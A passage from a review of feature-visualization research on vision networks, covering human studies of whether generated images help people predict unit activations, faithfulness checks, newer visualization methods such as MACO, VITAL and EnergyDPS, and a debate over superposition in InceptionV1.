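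Researchers still use optimization to visualize features in image models, now often with the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Gorton (2024) returned to the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders and found that some seemingly uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features. *SALVE* (2025) generates images for sparse autoencoder features using a total variation penalty and random transformations, as earlier work did for single neurons.

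## Experiments on whether visualizations help people

For several years after 2017, researchers judged feature visualizations mainly by looking at them. A picture that resembles a dog's ear is persuasive, but it helps someone understand a network only if it lets them predict what the network will do. In 2020 a group at the University of Tübingen began running controlled experiments to measure whether visualizations help people make such predictions.

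### Generated images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested images made with the Google group's 2017 method for channels of InceptionV1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very little. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly. Chance accuracy was 50 percent. The reference images were either generated images or photographs from ImageNet, and a control condition had no references.

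The team had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. To its surprise, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 92 percent of the time with photographs and 82 percent with generated images. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. On the trials they got right, they were more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

Generated images therefore contain useful information about a channel, but less than photographs do. The size of the gap is uncertain. When 23 new participants did the same task, they scored 91 percent with photographs and 72 percent with generated images. Many articles present a feature with a single strongly activating image. With one such reference image, the scores were 73 percent for photographs and about 65 percent for generated images.

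People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. It also made little difference whether the team chose channels at random or picked ones that looked especially interpretable, mostly from the *Feature Visualization* appendix. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed modest differences of either kind. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the generated images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

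### Covering part of a photograph

The first Tübingen task hardly tests the 2017 claim that optimization isolates causes. If all the reference images show a bird on a branch, a participant can match them to another image of a bird on a branch without knowing whether the bird or the branch activates the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that should be easier for people who know what activates a channel. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain 90×90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, if the channel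 detects birds and the photograph shows a bird on a branch, a generated image with a bird but no branch should make the answer easy.

The team recruited five groups of 50 online workers and gave each group a different kind of reference image, or none. It also calculated how well some simple rules would do without any references:

| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
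| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose covered area had less contrast | 63% |
| Generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, either alone, mixed with generated images or partly blurred | 66–67% |

Optimized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. This counts against the claim that people learn more about causes from optimized images than from photographs. Optimization could still isolate causes, because the images could contain information that people fail to use.

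The task may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. Participants did no better even with the partly blurred photographs, in which only the most important patch was sharp. Two of the paper's authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. Accuracy depended more on the channel than on the type of reference. A better test would use only photographs of two things that usually occur together, and cover one of them at a time.

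Fel and colleagues used a similar task to compare MACO with the 2017 recipe. They tested only the output units of three networks and had no group that saw photographs as references. Their experiment therefore can't show whether MACO closes the gap.

### Which networks are easiest to interpret?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1 (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

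With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for all the networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. People also did better with photographs than with generated images for every network on which the team tried both. The team made no generated images for vision transformers because researchers had not agreed on a method.

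InceptionV1 also did well with generated images. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples significantly outperformed every other network except InceptionV1. Part of InceptionV1's advantage here could come from the visualization method, which the Google group had developed on that network. The Tübingen team adjusted the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but not every setting. The visualization method can't explain why InceptionV1 also did well with photographs.

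These figures come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs had the highest and lowest activations in the dataset. For two of the networks, the team also used photographs from the 99th percentile of activations, which are only slightly less extreme. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images. People who had learned what activates a unit most strongly apparently knew little about the rest of its behavior.

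The ranking may be partly an artifact. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, because participants could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

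In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the vision transformer 80 percent. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer did better, scoring about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The same shortcut could have raised the scores in the first Tübingen experiments. However, photographs also beat generated images there when participants saw no weakly activating references, so the photographs' advantage doesn't depend on the shortcut.

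Colin and colleagues then compared six vision transformers with a different test, using features found by sparse autoencoders. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps of where it responds in them. They either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people:

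| Network | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions (maximum 1) | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, smaller, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose networks (CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO models) all scored lower than the network of similar size trained on labels. Features that respond in a small, well-defined area were easier to understand. Interpretability was not significantly correlated with performance on vision tasks, although six networks are too few to rule out a correlation.

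Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located and agreed on least. This is a problem for anyone who judges a visualization by how clear it seems. The study did not include InceptionV1. All participants saw the MACO images together with photographs, so the study doesn't show how much the MACO images helped.

### Finding planted faults

Photographs might not help when a network fails on something rare or absent in the available data. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark to test generated images in that situation, planting 12 faults in a ResNet50. Four faults are triggered by a pasted patch, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label the image "bullfrog". Four are triggered by a visual style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork, which can make the network label a photograph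 "cicada".

The team generated images with nine methods and recruited 1,000 people in ten groups. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants tried to pick each fault's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

Four of the methods were versions of feature visualization, made with Lucent. Each represented the image with either Fourier coefficients, as in the 2017 recipe, or a CPPN, and maximized either the logit of the fault's target class or the hidden neurons that most increased that logit. The Fourier versions showed no convincing success, but the CPPN version that maximized the logit was among the best methods on average. Activation maximization can therefore help people find faults, but the result depends heavily on the parameterization.

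Images of hidden neurons were less useful than images of the target class. Casper and colleagues suggested that a network usually detects a trigger with several neurons at once, and that pictures of single neurons add irrelevant details. The three best individual methods all search for adversarial patches, and the team had introduced two of them. Even with these methods, people found the right answer at most half the time, and no method worked for the style faults.

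The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the failures, since 12 faults and a multiple-choice survey measure a tool's value in only one way. However, networks learn planted faults unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that entries to a later contest with the same kind of task set a new record on the benchmark, but that helping people diagnose such faults reliably remained difficult.

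### In defense of visualization

Few researchers would rely on a single row of generated images. The circuits team spent months studying curve detectors and used several kinds of evidence, whereas participants in these experiments spent seconds on each question. Fel and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the images being used in isolation and partly to their lack of realism.

This is a reasonable defense of the circuits work, which never depended on the pictures alone. But there is little experimental evidence that combining tools helps. In the 2021 occlusion test, photographs and generated images together did no better than either alone. In the planted-fault benchmark, the group that saw images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Neither experiment resembles long study by an expert. To test whether the images help in that setting, one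 could give specialists several hours with a unit, withhold the generated images from half of them, and compare how well the two groups predict the unit's behavior.

A second defense is that photographs had an unfair advantage in the Tübingen task, because the new images were also photographs from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. They added that supporters of feature visualization had presented its independence from the dataset as a strength that should let it show more precisely what a unit detects.

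Their reply is convincing for ordinary photographs but not for unusual inputs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also points out that searching a dataset has its own biases. If a researcher collects every photograph above some activation threshold, many may only just exceed it, and a small change in the threshold can change many of the results. The planted-fault benchmark is a fairer test of what generated images can add, and feature visualization had mixed results on it.

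### More realistic images and automated scores

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) aims to make the images more realistic. Its method adjusts an image until the activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those for real photographs, rather than maximizing an activation. In a study, 58 participants rated these images higher than images from MACO and other methods, and described the intended class more accurately.

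For a hidden neuron, VITAL uses the photograph patches that activate it most as targets, and participants rated how well the generated image matched patches of this kind. A high rating shows that the method achieved its aim, but not that a person learns more from the generated image than from the patches themselves.

Görgün and colleagues also used CLIP as an automated judge. For ResNet50, CLIP recognized the intended class in 67 percent of VITAL's images, 13 percent of MACO's and 7 percent of those made with the 2017 recipe, compared with 69 percent of real photographs. But Casper and colleagues found that CLIP was worse than people at identifying planted faults from generated images, so its judgments can't simply replace human ones.

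The main reason to automate these experiments is that testing people takes a lot of time and money. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In a study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at photographs that activate a feature and then marked where it would respond in ten others. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

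*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* introduces automated measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they have several unrelated themes, and checks these measures against user studies. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed another measure in 2024, based on how similar images look. Colin and colleagues say that its scores correlate with human results, and that most of the differences in score between networks come from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

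## Whether visualizations describe how real photographs are processed

A generated image can be easy to interpret and still be misleading about how a network processes photographs. Optimization can produce any image that raises the activation, so it may reach a high activation in a way that no photograph does. For example, a photograph of a Labrador might raise the Labrador logit through detectors for fur, ears and snouts, while the generated image raises it through a mixture of textures that activates quite different detectors.

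Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this problem in InceptionV1. The team included researchers from the Tübingen experiments and Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. Most networks have not been tampered with, so the more important question was whether visualizations of an ordinary network are reliable.

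### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats share paws, fur and whiskers, so they should activate many of the same units on their way through the network. If the visualization for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate those units too. The team tested this with the output units, because everyone agrees on what a "cat" output is supposed to detect. The procedure was as follows:

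1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and generate ten images for each.
2. Run these images and real photographs through InceptionV1, leaving out any photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. At each layer, calculate the rank correlation between the activations of two images. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
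4. Average the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a visualization of its class.
5. Rescale the result so that 1 is the same-class average and 0 is the different-class average:

score = (r_vis − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

For example, if the correlations were 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for visualizations, the score would be 0.1. The team used only a sample of the possible pairs because comparing all of them would have taken about 1,800 years.

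The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, then rose. In those early layers, a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with the "cat" visualization as with a photograph of a pizza. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The team accepted that a visualization might reasonably differ from photographs in its edges and colors. But the scores stayed low even in layers that the Google group had described as detecting parts of objects, where a visualization of a cat should resemble a photograph of one.

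To test whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly, the team recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same NINCO class were still much more alike than a visualization of a class and a photograph from that class. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although visualizations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO photographs are.

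Geirhos and colleagues examined only output units, which come after all the network's other layers, so their conclusion that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images" is broader than their test. The Google group did much of its work on hidden units. A curve detector in mixed3b, for example, comes after only a few layers, and the circuits team had checked its behavior with photographs and drawings.

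The correlation also gives every activation in a layer equal weight, whether or not it affects the classification. Photographs of dogs often share lawns and blurred backgrounds, which a visualization packed with dog parts lacks. This difference would lower the score even if the network used the same detectors to recognize the dogs in both. Weighting each activation by its attribution to the class would better test whether the network processes the two images the same way.

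Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a class visualization as a summary of how the network recognizes photographs. The rise in similarity at the end does little to reduce the problem, because the image was optimized to activate the output unit, and similar activations in late layers can come from different activations in earlier layers.

*Feature Accentuation* repeats the check with a similar measure, and ordinary visualizations again do badly. Its own method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

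a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a is the target activation, h is the output of an earlier layer, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph's activations. With a moderate λ, the images resembled photographs of the class even more closely than those photographs resembled one another. The paper calls them "super-natural", but this is less strange than it sounds. An average face resembles most faces more than two random faces resemble each other.

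Some of that success comes from starting with a photograph and penalizing departures from it. A picture can also take a natural route through the network and still be an incorrect explanation. When the team exaggerated the "school bus" logit in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed considerably, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. The paper recommends adding an attribution map so that viewers don't draw the wrong conclusion.

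### What two extreme images can't tell

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could infer from a visualization even if the optimization worked perfectly. They treated a unit as a function f that turns an image into an activation. A perfect search finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activation values, f_max and f_min. Someone must then use these results to predict f(x) for a new photograph x.

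Someone who ignores the two images and always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. The team proved that no method using only the images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error, unless one already knows a lot about the function.

Two simple functions show why. Let x be a single number from 0 to 1 instead of an image:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)
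f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, f₁ runs flat along the bottom and climbs in the second half, while f₂ climbs in the first half and runs flat along the top. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat parts create ties for the minimum and maximum, but tilting them very slightly removes the ties and leaves nearly the same gap.)

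If x measures how closely a line resembles the ideal curve, f₁ and f₂ are both curve detectors, and their visualizations would be identical. But f₁ does not respond to a line that is less than halfway to the ideal, while f₂ responds fully to a half-formed curve.

A single ReLU unit can compute f₁, and f₂ needs only one ReLU and a subtraction. The result therefore still holds if one knows that f is a neural network, is made of straight pieces, or never decreases as x rises. Under the same conditions, one can't even guarantee correctly telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that f is convex (bowl-shaped) helps a little, but an error of a quarter of the range may still be unavoidable.

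The exceptions are very simple functions. A constant function has only one value, and two points determine a straight line in one variable. A strict enough limit on how fast f can change also helps. When each pixel has a limited range, the extremes of a weighted sum of many pixels don't always determine the weights. A different constraint, such as the fixed norm that Erhan's team used in 2009, can remove this problem.

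### Do researchers need a guarantee?

The group at Google supplemented the two pictures of a unit with dataset examples, diverse images and, later, the weights. Nobody there proposed to predict all of a unit's responses from two pictures. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a few more examples don't change the theorem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to those peaks.

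Photographs drawn at random from the whole range of a unit's activations, like those the circuits team used for curve detectors, show how often a description of the unit holds for photographs of that kind. Unlike the weights, they don't determine the unit's function, but people can rarely follow all the weights.

The theorem also describes the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the Tübingen experiments, in which people predicted activations better than chance. For every unit they judged correctly, there is another function with the same extreme images that they would have judged wrongly. The team's counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often networks learn functions like them, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. The theorem is a reason to check a visualization against new photographs, but the layer-by-layer comparison is better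 evidence about real networks.

If simpler functions are easier to infer from their extremes, people should find more linear units easier to interpret. The team looked at 84 units of InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann's group had measured how well people could interpret them. Starting from photographs that strongly activate a unit, they ran the optimization and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole run strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The team called the finding preliminary.

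They advise using feature visualization to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and running the layer-by-layer check on any new method.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

Several teams have tried to make the images more natural. MACO, from 2023, fixes the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients and optimizes only the phases. Fel and colleagues chose the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimize. They needed only two random transformations: adding noise and taking crops that cover about a quarter of the image.

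One of their tests, which resembles the comparison by Geirhos's team, measures how far a visualization lies from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. On the classifier FlexiViT, the distance was 1,473 for MACO and 1,815 for the 2017 recipe. On a ResNet, it was 1,248 for MACO and 1,837 for the 2017 recipe. MACO images were closer to photographs, but these numbers don't show whether they were close enough to say that the network processed both in the same way.

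As with the 2017 recipe, more natural images activated the unit less. In a separate test on FlexiViT, MACO's average logit rose from 5.12 to 11.7 when the team removed the transparency mask, the crops and the noise, but the images became less like real ones.

VITAL, from 2025, matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing one. For a class, Görgün and colleagues use 50 random training photographs. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions of the new image, and 2, 8, 0 and 4 in a photograph. The method proceeds as follows:

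1. Sort the photograph's values, which gives 0, 2, 4 and 8.
2. Assign them to the new image's positions by rank, so that its largest activation gets the largest value. The targets are 4, 0, 8 and 2.
3. Calculate the mean squared difference, (1 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 2.75, and change the image to reduce it.

When there are many photographs, the method first averages their sorted lists. Because it matches ranks instead of positions, the object can appear anywhere in the new image. Matching ranks also discourages the repeated eyes and snouts of older visualizations, since a channel that responds at one or two positions in the photographs can't respond everywhere in the new image.

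ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9 percent of VITAL's images, 29.4 percent of MACO's and 21.3 percent of those from a version of the 2017 method. The last figure may be unfair to the original method, because the team ran that version with MACO's settings. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, scored 100 percent.

For 90 hidden neurons, the team compared the activations from generated images with those from the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. The score is roughly the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than one of these photographs does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for the 2017 method. MACO and the 2017 method are designed to maximize activation, but in this test their images usually activated the neurons less than the photographs did.

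VITAL should do well on the check that Geirhos and colleagues proposed, but that would be weak evidence because VITAL optimizes something very similar to what the check measures. An experiment on "agaric", a class of mushroom, is more informative. VITAL normally produced a whole mushroom, but when Görgün's team weighted the activations by their relevance to the class, the stem disappeared and mainly the cap remained. This suggests that the network relies on the cap. The team describes a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and making it faithful to the network's reasoning.

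### Sampling instead of maximizing

Zhou and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation of the feature under study. They draw images from

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where β controls how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

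Take a world with only three images and set β to 1:

| Image | p | s | p · exp(s) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no response | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Less common, weak response | 0.09 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Rare, strong response | 0.01 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.56 |

The rare image goes from 1 percent of the samples to 56 percent, and the average activation rises from 0.14 to about 2.9. But a third of the samples still show an image that doesn't activate the feature at all. With β = 2, the rare image makes up more than 99 percent of the samples, and the method is nearly a search for the maximum again.

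For the same three images, a small change in a plain cutoff greatly changes the result. At a cutoff of 1, the weak response makes up nine tenths of what remains, but at a cutoff slightly above 1, only the strong response remains.

Researchers could use the learned priors of 2016 to maximize log p(x) + βs(x), which peaks at the same image as q. Zhou's team objects that the peak of a distribution can be very atypical of it. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nobody should expect to see it. The image at the peak of q may be just as atypical of the images q describes.

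To draw samples, the team uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the generator predicts the finished image, the vision model computes the feature's activation for that prediction, and the gradient nudges the next step towards a higher activation. The team calls this method EnergyDPS.

One test compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model with text. It used 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, and each method was adjusted to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. However, nobody tested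 whether those descriptions predicted the features' responses to new photographs, so the raters could have agreed on the wrong idea.

### Is the realism coming from the generator?

Fel's team avoided learned priors because a generator can add details of its own, as it may have done with the grass in the lawn-mower images of 2016. *DEXTER* (2025) relies heavily on such a prior. It searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate an image that produces a high activation, so the result depends on the generator and on what the prompt can express.

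EnergyDPS has no prompt, but in one experiment Zhou's team pushed four images increasingly hard towards a fixed text description while keeping their activations nearly the same, between 16.1 and 17.7. The content changed substantially, which suggests that the activation alone doesn't determine what a picture shows and that the generator's biases also shape it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favor plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

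MACO uses the least information from photographs, only an average spectrum. VITAL has no generator, but it matches the statistics of the photographs it is given. For the network with the planted emoji fault, those would be ordinary photographs of bullfrogs, so VITAL would probably produce a frog instead of the emoji.

The check by Geirhos's team can't catch this kind of mistake, as they point out. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit detects only the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check. Researchers could catch the mistake by removing first the cow and then the grass from the picture, and measuring the activation each time.

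## InceptionV1 as a shared test model

Geirhos and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer comparison on InceptionV1. The Tübingen experiments also began with it, and Hamblin and colleagues were still taking features from its layers in 2024. By then, many laboratories in the field shared the 2014 classifier as a small, well-studied test model.

InceptionV1 came from Google and was small enough to run easily, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* had a picture of nearly every channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives another reason for using it, that its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful". In 2018 the team didn't know why, but was trying to find out, hoping to learn how to design interpretable networks on purpose.

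Everyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets the same weights, so unit 55 of mixed4e is the same neuron in every laboratory. The Google group published its pictures of cats, foxes and cars in 2017, and someone who doubted the description nine years later could examine the same neuron. Sharing a network also helps researchers build on earlier results. Kim's team could check the dumbbell claim, and Dhamdhere's team the attribution formula, on the network that had produced them.

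Researchers who share one test network may mistake its peculiarities for properties of all networks. Picking a network because its neurons look meaningful is also a poor way to find out how meaningful neurons usually are. In the Tübingen tests with photographs, this bias seems to have been small, since people did about equally well on all nine networks. The problem may be more serious for the theory of superposition.

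### Superposition and other causes of mixed neurons

*Zoom In* introduced superposition to explain one circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over dog units. The general theory is that a network with more features than neurons packs several unrelated features into each neuron.

For example, two neurons can hold three features. Let a cat produce the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a bridge (1, 1). The next layer can recover all three:

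cat = max(0, n₁ − n₂)
car = max(0, n₂ − n₁)
bridge = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

| Photograph | n₁ | n₂ | Cat | Car | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme fails when a cat and a car appear together, because the next layer then detects a bridge. Neuron n₁ responds to both cats and bridges, but studying cats and bridges would never explain the pairing, since another training run might have paired cats with something else.

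A mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition, though. A layer may have no more features than neurons but store them along directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated layers of the Network Dissection experiment. The things a neuron responds to may also share a property that nobody has noticed.

Sparse autoencoders look for the underlying features in either case. A common version, used in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), computes

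z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is an activation vector and b is a constant vector. The matrix W_enc gives a score to each of a large set of candidate features, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W_dec rebuilds the activations from what remains. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂. In the example above, an autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from the cat and car features together or from the bridge feature alone. If k is 1, it has to use the bridge.

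In 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations that the known neurons covered. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features with a more consistent meaning.

This is good evidence that looking at neurons one at a time misses features. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because features could lie along directions that don't line up with the neurons even if there were enough neurons for every feature. Some of the new curve detectors could also be two neurons with neighboring orientations firing together for a curve at an angle in between. But this doesn't explain the interpretable features that Gorton traced partly to seemingly uninterpretable neurons.

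### The case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, rejected the conclusion drawn from the car-and-dog circuit. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

He says that faults in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak visualization tools made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that other designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network, but he reports that 99 to 100 percent are easily interpretable in the improved one.

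That comparison changes both the network and the tools. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so the tools can't explain the whole difference. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, reports that the new tools also made the original network considerably more interpretable. Scoring both networks with both sets of tools would show how much each change contributed.

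#### The cat-and-car neuron

Unit 55 of mixed4e became the field's standard example of a polysemantic neuron. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team now thinks the unit detects a V shape. The pointed face of a fox, a flame, the tapered front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, push it in the negative direction.

The team adjusted the regularization so that the optimization follows the route that real photographs take through the network, a property that Geirhos and colleagues had found missing. It also studied what makes the neuron most negative. Leiphone attributes the older pictures to the large number of cats and dogs in ImageNet. An optimizer that maximizes activation will add whiskers and fur to a V shape if they raise the activation slightly.

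The explanation is plausible, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* had already noted that concepts sharing a neuron usually look alike. The negative images are weaker evidence because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. A complete explanation must also account for cat legs, which AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* lists among the things that activate the neuron.

A computer can draw a V as easily as a curve, so the circuits team's tests with drawings would work here too. If plain drawn Vs activate the neuron strongly and cat faces with rounded outlines do not, the new description is right. Without such a test, "V shape" is a better guess than "cats and cars", but both are guesses based on looking at pictures.

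#### The car among the dogs

The car-and-dog circuit matters more to the theory. Superposition requires later neurons that separate the mixed features, like the three formulas in the example above. In 2020, *Zoom In* assumed such neurons existed. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". He also says that the car-and-dog circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

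According to Leiphone, the team reached this conclusion by having AI agents trace gradients through the circuit and remove connections one at a time. The supposed dog units turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, such as cars seen from the front and the dogs in many photographs. Their signal then continues to both the car and dog classes.

This evidence is stronger than new pictures would be, because removing a connection tests what it does. If the evidence holds up, the idea that led many researchers to train sparse autoencoders started from a misreading of one circuit in one network, though the idea could still be true.

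#### Ten neurons instead of 480

Cammarata also tried to induce superposition. Leiphone reports that he cut mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features to share them, these ten should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. Instead, each was interpretable but more general. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten separate curve detectors, and two others covered round shapes in general.

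The test may be too severe to settle the question. Superposition depends on directions that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 480 neurons and 0.32 for 10. Features that share ten neurons would therefore interfere with one another about seven times as much, so a network that used superposition in the full layer might well be unable to use it in the small one.

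Cammarata has broader evidence from versions of the improved network that span a 300-fold range in size, all of which were legible. A small version might have a single neuron for all kinds of cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds.

### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing starts responding to something close to it, then to something close to that. One neuron in a language model started with the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example from Leiphone, an image neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

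Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call this neuron polysemantic, and by the usual definition it is. The dispute is over why it responds to both. If each step from one to the other follows from the one before, a researcher can hope to predict what else the neuron responds to, and can study the network directly. If the grouping is arbitrary, the researcher has to undo it before studying the network.

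The idea's weakness is that a chain with enough links can connect almost anything. Watching a neuron during training helps, because it shows whether the intermediate steps occurred in that order. Cammarata did this with the neurons he found hardest to interpret in the retrained original, and saw them start responding to neighboring concepts. A useful control would be to mix random pairs of concepts with real pairs from neurons, and compare how often judges find a convincing link for each kind.

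### How clean is clean?

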